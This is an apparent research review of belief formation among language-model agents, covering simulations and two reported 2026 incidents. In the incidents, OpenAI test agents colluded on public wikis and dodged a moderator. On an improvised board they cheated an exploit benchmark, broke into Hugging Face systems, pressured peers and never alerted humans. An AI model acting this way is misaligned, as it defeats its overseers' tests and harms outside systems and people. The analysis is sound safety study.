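Bara measured these correlations by having many instances of one small model estimate a fictional company's revenue from a memo. The memo's own error, which all the instances shared, produced a correlation of 0.33. With that correlation alone, ten reports would be worth about 2.5 independent ones. But the instances also misread the memo in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.72 between their reading errors. Together, these bring ρ to about 0.81, so ten reports are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. When Bara treated reports on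 the same memo as independent, a confidence range meant to contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time did so 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32.

Mixing models should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that different language models make correlated errors, and that more capable models' errors are more correlated. Copies of the same model may also be especially likely to accept one another's mistakes. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model adopts a wrong answer more often if it already found that answer plausible, and it is likely to find a copy's mistakes plausible.

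### How agents combine what they hear

In a network, a full Bayesian would have to work out how much of each neighbour's belief came from its own earlier messages, which quickly becomes impractical. Non-Bayesian social learning is a simpler model. In every round, each agent updates on its own new evidence by Bayes' rule and then averages the result with its neighbours' beliefs. Agent k's new belief in a hypothesis θ is proportional to

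∏ ψ_ℓ(θ)^a_ℓk

Here ψ_ℓ(θ) is the probability that neighbour ℓ gives to θ after looking at its own evidence, and a_ℓk is the share of its trust that agent k places in that neighbour. An agent counts as its own neighbour, and the shares add up to 1. If ten agents each give a claim a probability of 70 per cent, averaging leaves it at 70 per cent, which is right if the agents are copies but far too cautious if they are independent sources.

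The caution does no lasting harm if new evidence keeps arriving. The agents almost surely end up certain of the truth under four conditions: information can travel from any agent to any other, no agent rules out the truth at the start, no single observation can settle the matter, and for every false hypothesis, at least one agent receives evidence that distinguishes it from the truth.

Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, tested the model at EPFL, a Swiss university. Networks of 12 and 23 agents had to identify a film from descriptive tags such as "crime". For 15 rounds, each agent received a new tag, stated its probabilities, saw its neighbours' probabilities and revised its own. The agents settled on the right film, and their beliefs closely followed the model's predictions, which assumed equal trust in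 every neighbour. The prompts took the agents through the model's two steps one at a time, which makes the match less surprising. The test included no liars, though some agents in the larger network occasionally received a tag from the wrong film.

One liar can badly mislead an agent that trusts every source equally. Suppose the agent averages the log-odds of four beliefs about a claim. Three are honest and stand at 90 per cent, while the liar's is 0.1 per cent. The result is 48 per cent, so the liar's extreme statement has cancelled out the three honest ones.

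Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, used a simulation called CoevolveSim to study which features of a population matter when nobody tells the agents how to combine beliefs. They placed 48 agents in a network and asked them whether medical statements, such as that terbutaline treats asthma, were correct. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw its neighbours' roles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure. Some populations ran on one general model, while others also included models with extra training in fields such as medicine or chemistry.

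Giving agents of the same model different roles, such as "chemist", made them change their minds more, but mostly back and forth. The share holding the most common view rose by only 3 or 4 percentage points, compared with 17 to 19 points for specialist models. Part of that difference is an artefact, because the specialist populations began at about 70 per cent agreement, while most of the others began unanimous and could not rise further. Matching roles to training, such as by calling the medical model a physician, had no detectable effect on consensus. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it does not show whether the agents should have listened to the physician. All the models were small and came from a single family.

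Network structure changed the size of some effects but never their direction. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) likewise found, in simulations of up to 10,000 agents, that the network's connectivity did not explain the outcome. With four of the eight models tested, whole populations confidently adopted false claims. In CoevolveSim, an agent's current view and the overall split of opinion were enough to predict closely how consensus developed, much as in the majority-following law for arbitrary letters.

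Following the majority would matter less if agents chose well whom to copy. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), groups of 16 language-model agents searched a grid for the highest payoff. For 15 rounds, each agent saw where three neighbours had searched and what they had earned. The agents chose a spot close to a neighbour's last choice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people in an earlier experiment. People who copied more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.90 for search programs that built a statistical map of the payoffs, but only 0.25 for the language-model agents.

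He and colleagues interpret this as agents copying a neighbour's position without much regard to its payoff. But the agents also had little worth copying early on, since nearly all began at the exact centre of the grid. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised the correlation to 0.42 and the average payoff by 9 points out of 100. All the agents ran on one model, gpt-oss-120b, so the weak correlation may not hold for other models.

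### Ability and disposition

Anthropic thinks AI agents weigh testimony badly mainly because they don't use their ability to weigh it well unless prompted, rather than because they lack that ability. In its view, every model it tested understands that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but lacks "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting."

Models clearly have some ability to discount reports that depend on each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models three reports from each of two sources and stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. At one level of dependence, three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both weighted them at 1.70, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.64. When the reports were in fact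 independent, an instruction to count each source only once made the two stronger models perform worse, because they obeyed it and discarded good evidence.

Models differ widely in whether they believe the source they recognise as more reliable. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting claims from two sources. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it accepted. Then they swapped the sources' records. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, named the better source 99.5 per cent of the time, yet the swap had no effect on which claim it accepted. GPT-6 Sol also recognised the better source, and it changed its choice every time the records were swapped. The swap had an intermediate effect on Claude Opus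 4.7, of 33 percentage points. For two other Qwen models, adding a rule about how to weigh evidence increased the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 points, so those models could use the records but mostly had not done so without the rule. The same rule had almost no effect on a smaller Qwen model.

The agents in Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tests also failed mainly because of disposition, since they did well once they had to disclose what they knew. CoevolveSim measures disposition too, because its prompts left the weighing to the agents. The film experiment is closer to a test of ability, because its prompts told the agents when to combine beliefs. The scout experiment doesn't separate disposition from ability. That would require a comparison with listeners that had been warned about a liar.

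A prompt or a rule of discussion may be enough to fix a poor disposition, but an agent that cannot do the weighing needs a better model or outside help.

### Steering what a group believes

Most participants in the experiments so far were trying to find or report the truth. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some participants are instructed to change everyone else's mind. They simulated online discussions among 200 language-model agents with profiles based on real Reddit users, and added 80 agents that always argued against the majority view. After 50 rounds, opposition to capitalism was 33 percentage points higher than without the added agents. Opposition to abortion was 12.5 points higher, but opposition to feminism was only half a point higher.

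He and colleagues attribute these differences to the strength of the consensus, which they call weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. Their figures do not fit this explanation well, since without the added agents 89 per cent ended in favour of capitalism and 80 per cent in favour of feminism. How easily agents are swayed may depend on the particular opinion in less regular ways. In *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks*, Hilbert reports from over a million simulated opinion changes that agents' values were the hardest for peers to shift from yes to no, but the easiest to shift from no to yes.

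On abortion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, and influence began at about 40. In a group of 50 simulated people, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised the opposing share from 10 to 43 per cent. When the 80 agents left after 10 rounds, their lasting effect was about 1 percentage point, but when they left after 30 rounds it was 5.5 points. By then the others were repeating the arguments to one another, so removing the agents did not undo their influence. These results do not measure how real people would respond.

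An ideal reasoner that knew one operator controlled all 80 agents would count their posts as roughly one opinion. But Bara's proof applies here too, because nobody can tell from the posts alone whether they express 80 independent opinions. Someone would have to reveal who runs the agents or where their claims come from, and the operator has a strong incentive not to.

Even reliable lie detection would not stop agents from being misled by true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents reading a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge that could see the original material. The evidence in the feed was truthful, but the agents connected the pieces without verifying the connection. When several agents made the same connection, their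 agreement looked like independent confirmation.

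## The wiki that test agents used to help one another

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what each agent could read. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, agents run by OpenAI left thousands of notes for one another on a few small public wikis that any visitor could edit. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and OpenAI had meant them only to read the web. The wikis kept old versions of their pages, so researchers could later work out what each agent could have seen before it wrote.

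### How the agents came to use a wiki

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with a web browser. It had to answer a question that required a number from a public statistics site. After answering, it received a variation of the question, usually ten to ninety minutes later, for five or six rounds in all. The sandbox was then destroyed, along with the agent's memory. Several agents received the same task at about the same time but progressed at different speeds. An agent on its fourth question could therefore write down its questions and answers so far, and an agent still on its second could use them to prepare.

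The sandbox mostly limited agents to GET requests, which fetch web pages and should not change anything on a website. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that UseModWiki, a wiki program more than twenty years old, also accepts edits through GET requests. An agent that could open a page on a wiki running this program could therefore also rewrite it. Most of the activity was on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

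The first agents on DseWiki posted lists of links. A volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and began deleting the lists. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June some agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief flurry in early July. In *Import AI 472*, Clark quotes the investigators' finding that the activity plummeted a day after OpenAI found out about it.

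Those investigators were four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. They found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents, and published their report and data on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The company has since acknowledged the episode. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found more websites with similar activity, so the published record probably covers only part of what the agents wrote.

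This was collusion, since the agents undermined a test that OpenAI was running and a volunteer spent weeks clearing up after them.

### What a newcomer could see

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia analysed the released data in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026). The data contain 14,591 versions of 4,579 pages. They left out human editors and any agent that never wrote on a page about a test task. This excluded 753 usernames that had spent a single evening posting links to a government data set. The remaining data covered 1,201 usernames and 5,929 edits. Including all the agents did not change the conclusions.

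The median username was active for two hours, while the median page stayed up for about fifteen days before the moderator deleted it. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that anything one group of agents passed on to the next must have gone through the pages. But Willison suggests that if OpenAI was training a model on these tasks, the training could have taught later agents which wiki to use. Murtuza (2026) notes in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* that the investigators could not tell whether the tasks were for training or evaluation.

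A new agent could see the page it had opened and the feed, a list of the latest edits across the whole wiki. It then had to choose where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message. For each choice, the probability that an agent picked an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see.

Newcomers who added to an existing page chose pages roughly in proportion to their share of the last 100 lines of the feed. For example, they chose a page with a fifth of those lines about a fifth of the time. The best-fit line for all such choices has a slope of 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportionality. A page's visibility in the feed mattered more than its number of past authors. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, agents were eight times as likely to choose one with ten lines in the feed as one with a single line. Among equally visible pages, having a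 few past authors roughly doubled a page's chances, but having fifty made no further difference.

De Marzo and colleagues then simulated agents that start a new page 26 per cent of the time and otherwise edit a page picked at random from the last 100 lines of the feed. Each edit puts a page back at the top of the feed, where the next agent is more likely to pick it, so a few pages become crowded even though no agent prefers them. In the simulation, 2.8 per cent of pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1 per cent on the real wiki.

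The agents built their usernames from pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. If two in ten of the latest names included "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. The common pieces changed within days, from "Watcher" on 17 June to "Scout" on 20 June. In the simulation, each newcomer combined three pieces, copying a piece from one of the last thirty names with probability 0.93 and inventing one with probability 0.07. This produced 252 different pieces, compared with the real 256, and the most common piece appeared in 477 names, compared with the real 432. The researchers had picked 0.07 to match these two results, so the better evidence is that the simulation also reproduced how common all the other pieces were. The same kind of model describes changing fashions in baby names.

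### How agents worded their messages

For wording, the researchers compared 17 pairs of competing forms. Some were names coined on the wiki, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. Others were near-synonyms, such as "relay" and "bridge", or typographic habits, such as "1,234" and "1234". One formula describes them all:

P(A|ρ) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on the page. If the page has neither form, ρ is the share among the last thirty uses anywhere on the wiki. μ_A is the probability that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μ_B is the probability that it writes B when it sees only A. These minimum probabilities represent the agent's own habits. Suppose both are 0.1 and 80 per cent of the uses on the page are A. The next agent then writes A with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74.

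The two floors add up to an average of 0.09 for the coined names and 0.28 for the typographic habits. An agent is unlikely to write a coined name unless it has seen it, but an agent that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 per cent of the time.

In this example the form with an 80 per cent share gets slightly less than 80 per cent of new uses. Agents following this rule do not widen a lead, unlike the agents that became unanimous about meaningless letters. If they all read the whole wiki, leads that arose by chance would gradually fade. But each agent mostly copied the page it was writing on. In 348 cases the majority form on the page differed from the recent majority form across the wiki, and the agent used the page's form 72 per cent of the time.

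As a result, customs varied from page to page. Two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages. The gap was 15 points in a simulation that combined the rules for choosing a page and for wording a message.

The agents probably didn't copy wording mainly to be understood. That could explain why they copied coined names, which a reader might not recognise otherwise. But they copied typographic habits almost as closely (a slope of 0.86, against 0.94 for coined names), although any reader can understand a number with or without a comma. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text in front of them, and this may explain much of the copying. A custom that forms this way doesn't require agents to expect anything about what others will do, so it supports the belief claim less than the naming game does.

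### Whoever writes first

On a new page, the first agent's choice strongly affects what later agents write. Suppose it writes A and both floors are again 0.1. The second agent then writes A with probability 0.9. If every later agent follows the rule, A's expected share is 84 per cent after ten uses and 71 per cent after a hundred. If both floors were zero, no agent would ever write B. In the very long run, A's share moves towards μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), which depends only on the agents' habits and not on what the first agent wrote. Most pages never got that far, because the median page received its first and last edits about an hour apart.

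De Marzo and colleagues see this as the most serious safety problem in their results. Anyone who writes on a page before the agents arrive, or while few are active, can set the custom for those that follow, without access to the models or their prompts. In a human group, some older members would remember doing things differently, but here every agent was new. The researchers expect invented material, including procedures and claims about the right answer, to be the easiest to plant.

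Their data support this better for names and procedures than for answers. None of the 17 pairs offers a choice between a true and a false statement, and an agent may copy "#4" from a page and still check the number beside it. How readily it would accept a false number probably depends on the model, as it did with the lying scouts.

### What the agents did not build

The wiki had no categories or page directory, and the agents never made an index, though they could have. When the activity ended, 3,769 pages were live, with only 1,022 links between them, and 88 per cent of pages had no incoming link. Once a page had dropped out of the feed, an agent could find it only by guessing its name. When agents added to an existing page for the first time, the page appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed 89 per cent of the time. Later agents probably never found much of what earlier agents had worked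 out, even though it was still online.

The wiki may have lacked an index partly because agents copy what they see, and nobody had made an index for them to copy. Maintaining an index also takes time and mostly benefits others, as maintaining shared software tests does.

Some agents did plan ahead. The ZZZ backups only make sense if their makers expected the moderator to continue through the alphabet. Murtuza found 53 usernames that recreated pages the moderator had deleted. Some posts discussed ways to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). These agents acted on beliefs about a person, and none of the copying models include such beliefs.

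Murtuza also reports that pages received about 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, and takes this as a sign that deletion worked. But most pages were busy for only about an hour, so edits would have fallen anyway.

### Why the agents helped at all

The copying models do not explain why agents wrote anything. In the page simulation, every agent makes as many edits as its real counterpart did, so the willingness to write is built in. Copying could explain some of that willingness, since an agent that opens a page full of answers may add its own, but the first agent to post an answer had no example to follow.

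Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested when agents start sharing information. Five copies of a model each predicted the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions from a limited number of measurements, and were scored only on their own predictions. The prompt mentioned a message board but did not tell the agents to use it. Groups running GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, while groups running Claude Opus 5.5 posted none.

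What the agents learned about each other affected how much they shared. GPT-6.1 Sol agents with 16 measurements per function posted about three and a half messages per run before any of them had read another agent's message, whether or not their functions were the same. After that they posted about 32 more if they all had the same functions, but only about 8 more if they had none in common. Eichhorn and colleagues attribute the difference to agents recognising that the others' data were relevant to them. The model and the scoring were the same in both cases, so this is better evidence for the belief claim than any of the wiki's shared spellings. It is still imperfect, because agents with the same functions also had more to gain from sharing.

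Another version replaced the message board with a shared folder that the instructions did not mention. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. When it contained a note from an invented agent asking to share data, Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run in which measurements were scarce. Seeing a similar request may have drawn later agents into the wiki, but this does not explain how the first ones began communicating.

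The test agents may have started by writing notes for themselves. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents a shared store for saving intermediate results, but described it as part of each agent's own workspace. No agent knew that the others existed. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's half. Both agents in the pair reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment, and in 47 of 50 in a second, separately built version. They never did so when each agent had a private store.

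Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared place, as when termites build a nest. It can depend on a single instruction. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the sentence telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Agents can therefore coordinate usefully without any belief about other agents.

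The wiki agents did address one another, in messages such as "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort." Murtuza counted vocabulary of this kind, such as "relay" or references to a round, in 31.6 per cent of edits. Many of the other edits came from single agents adding to their own long pages of links. In Murtuza's corrected statistical test, edits close together on a page came from the same agent more often than chance would predict. The first version of the test had appeared to show strong coordination between agents, but only because it discarded every pair of edits by the same agent before counting.

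Self-interest explains why agents asked for answers better than it explains why they gave them. In the experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, sharing could benefit everyone involved. Agents running Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.94 out of 1 with the board and 0.63 without it. On the wiki, an agent on its last question gained nothing by helping one on its second, and would not exist long enough to be helped in return. According to Murtuza's summary of the investigators' report, at least one agent gave up some of its own performance to pass information to another that had fallen behind. Such behaviour might come from training models to be helpful, or from an agent treating another copy's success as its own, and the posts alone are not enough to tell which.

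### What nobody logged

The public data include what each agent wrote and what was visible at the time, but not what it read, so some of the apparent copying could have another cause. If a fifth of the agents under test have a question about OECD statistics, their edits to OECD pages will fill about a fifth of the feed. A newcomer then has a one in five chance of having the same task and choosing the same page, even if it never looks at the feed. Agents could also base their usernames on their tasks, and "OECD" was common in usernames on 20 June. The coined wordings are harder to explain without copying, because an agent that had seen only "#4" hardly ever wrote "R4".

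Usernames are also an imperfect guide to how many agents took part, since an agent could change its name and several could share one. Agents that only read answers do not appear in the data. The 1,201 usernames could belong to most of the agents that used the wiki or to a helpful minority, and without logs of who read the wiki, there is no way to tell how common it was to take answers without contributing any.

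## How 1,200 test agents organised themselves on a message board

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, a few weeks after the wiki case, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. They set out to cheat on the test they were taking, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The wiki's records do not show what its agents read or thought, but for this larger case investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote out before acting.

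Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the episode, and published their account as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

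Many of the transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They describe these analysts as often unreliable. The analysts made errors that nobody caught for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so the record may make the agents look kinder and better organised than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the break-in, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The other 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators had no chance to question. OpenAI removed some details and limited verbatim excerpts of reasoning to thirty, so many of the agents' thoughts appear only in paraphrase.

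### What drew the agents together

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the code cannot be obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with budgets that let them run for days. The agents shared a service for installing software, where they could see traces of one another's activity. One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible and used the service to post a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

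Most of the agents that used the board were stuck on tasks they had failed to solve by the permitted methods. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning allowances, which let them keep working after they failed, were also more likely to take part.

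They also wanted much the same thing, a general way to pass an impossible task. One agent's success would not reduce another's, so their interests hardly clashed. But finding such a method took work, and an agent could have left that to others and used the result, just as every agent would rather somebody else maintained the shared software tests. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. New arrivals often joined whatever project was under way without much thought about whether it would help them.

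*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the start of the incident. Listing a shared board in one line of the agents' configuration was enough to get agents coordinating on it. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so none of them shared a key there. Agents that need help may be more likely to use a board than agents that could give it.

### How the agents divided the work

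Most entries on the board were fragments of files, which agents split into many pieces to share. The rest were mainly conversation. The investigators counted about 37,000 messages containing information or ideas, 19,000 containing a question or request, and fewer than 4,000 explicit coordination signals. Agents addressed one another by name, and some with identical tasks formed teams.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. The older agent was running out of budget and sent the newcomer its notes. The investigators call this successor PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of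 it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

Nobody had appointed this agent, and it never controlled the whole group. Its share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, as other agents took over coordinating the break-in. It stood out at the start because it had a set of notes and a lot of time left, which would make any agent worth listening to.

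The agents also developed signals for managing what they shared. An "owner" was responsible for a file or a project. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, and VETO or STOP to block an action. In one team, a shared file owned by an agent called B disappeared, and B did not reply. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore it, unsure whether breaking the single-writer rule was worse than having no file. D recalled an earlier case in which an agent had waited a while before stepping in. D then announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D and left the file alone.

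D used a precedent to predict what the others would accept, and it acted on that prediction without needing to fear B. This is closer to a norm than anything on the wiki, where agents copied one another's spelling but rarely had a reason to care whether the others approved.

The board's mailboxes show how a convention can spread because agents see a use for it. As the main list of messages grew too long to read comfortably, one agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told its peers how to leave messages in its mailbox. The next day, an agent looked at another agent's mailbox, reasoned that a short list would be easier to read than the main one, and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. That agent copied what it saw, as the wiki agents did, but it also expected others to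 write to the new address.

Names on the board were unreliable because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted as another and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each published one key and kept a matching key secret, which was needed to produce a valid signature. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

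A signature proves that two messages came from the same key holder, but not who first claimed the name or whether the message is worth obeying. Official identities for agents would have to establish who first claimed a name. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Where coordination failed

The signals worked only when agents chose to respect them. One agent announced a risky step and promised to stop if anyone vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Nobody answered in time, so it went ahead. Another agent issued a HOLD, then found that someone had changed the shared files anyway. It suspected that whoever did it was "reckless or malign", in the investigators' paraphrase, and began reversing the change. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's automated output was blocking others' work and that the agent had ignored requests to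 pause.

Neither account describes a regular penalty for ignoring a HOLD. Agents could complain and sometimes undo the damage. Some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data, which is conflict in the narrow sense.

Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of this coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They think the group reached some technical milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some experiments needed a volunteer. But the group never achieved its main aim in the period they studied.

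### The false belief that organised the work

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had found a way to obtain the secret code for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. As far as the investigators could tell, any agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the code.

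Projects to get past this imaginary check probably made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the break-in. The break-in came from the same effort, because the agents hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scoring worked. OpenAI notes that none of this improved the agents' scores.

The belief was reasonable, because the agents' instructions included a warning that any other approach would fail, and the published paper on ExploitGym describes a check of this kind. But most of the agents' agreement came from those same few texts. PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was strict, and others repeated it. Hundreds of agents repeating one reading of one paper add little evidence, like the copies in Bara's experiment that all read the same memo.

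It was also very hard to test. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so an agent that passed could not tell the others. Some agents tried to arrange for information about their own scoring to reach the board after they stopped, but the most successful attempt revealed only a fragment of how the scorer ran.

The group did better with beliefs that it could test in public. The agents' working environments occasionally reset, and nobody knew why. An early theory was that memory shortages caused the resets, but agents dropped it after several of them reported resets without any shortage. When an agent confidently forecast the next reset and nothing happened, others quickly pointed out the mistake. Similarly, PHASEONE[big] asked agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the programs in the test. They found none, and PHASEONE[big] seems to have lost interest in the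 break-in.

The false belief also affected what agents thought they had to lose. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its code, because they thought the scorer would find this in its transcript and disqualify it. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their codes. A poisoned agent believed its task was probably lost, which made it a good candidate for experiments that might end its run.

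This is the best evidence so far from outside a laboratory that a belief can organise a population. If the same agents, with the same goals, had known how the scoring worked, they could have submitted their codes on the first night and stopped. They would still have cheated, but they would not have had their main reason for the break-in. There is no comparison group to confirm this. The belief was also about a scorer rather than other agents, so the case supports the general idea that order depends on belief better than the narrower idea that agents' beliefs about each other matter most.

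### Why almost everyone joined the break-in

The break-in involved over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, though some may have taken part only briefly. Participation was about 20 per cent when one agent showed that a way in worked, and then rose rapidly.

That looks like the majority-following in the letter experiments, where a lead grows because each agent sees it. But the agents had also just learned that one project was succeeding while the others had stalled. That news alone might have led an agent to switch, so we can't tell from the curve alone how much of the rush was conformity.

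Many agents recognised that the break-in was outside their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that had concluded it was an intended part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the break-in was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." By citing its peers, the agent treated their behaviour as permission, although they had no more authority to give it than the agent did.

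A few agents refused to take part, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the activity "clearly unethical". Another agent wanted to email a real person to ask for access to data, and asked the board for consent or a veto. One agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent dropped it. A single objection was enough, perhaps because the agent had asked for one. Both agents were probably otherwise involved in the hacking.

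The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, recreated steps of the incident with publicly available models and found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour. Agents rarely raised ethical objections while working on the step that involved outside systems, but when asked to reflect afterwards, they recognised that they had cheated and that it was wrong. Anthropic's view that agents lack the disposition to act on what they know may also apply here.

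### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could crash an agent's environment or make its task impossible to finish, while the results would mostly benefit others. PHASEONE[big] assigned long-running agents as recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part.

The recruiters could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run such an experiment and then asked for a two-hour delay. A recruiter replied that it had no score left to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should "please honor commit". KAM1196A noted that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead. It concluded "We'll honor", but the investigators could not confirm that it did. Another agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to sacrifice its run. It agreed after concluding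 that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

These agents believed they were giving up less than the word "sacrifice" implies, because they were wrong about how they would be scored. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing if it carries on and no chance if it volunteers. A slight inclination to help others is then enough to make it volunteer, since doing so lowers its chance of passing by only 2 percentage points. If it knew that it could submit its code and pass, volunteering would mean giving up a nearly certain pass.

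Agents did weigh the risks. One agent proposed an experiment that several others tried at risk to their own tasks. The proposer withdrew when its own turn came, because it estimated that the danger to its task outweighed the likely benefit. After another agent tried to force a reset and never returned, its peers warned everyone against repeating the attempt. Agents with nothing to gain still helped in smaller ways, such as passing on their notes as their runs ended. The investigators found a few explicit trades of favours, but these were a very small part of the traffic.

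### Weighing the explanations

Common interest explains a great deal. AI analysts classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or access | 66 |
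| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely. The gap between the top and bottom rows is still large enough to suggest that most agents joined because they thought it might help them pass. But common interest cannot explain why some agents volunteered to collect information that would arrive after they had stopped running, because they had nothing to gain from it.

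Training probably explains why the agents organised so readily. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official communication tool. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases of agents without the tool improvising their own channels, and training then reinforced this behaviour. The more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common as training continued. The research model had also been in training while an earlier improvised board existed, so the idea was not new to it when the July test began.

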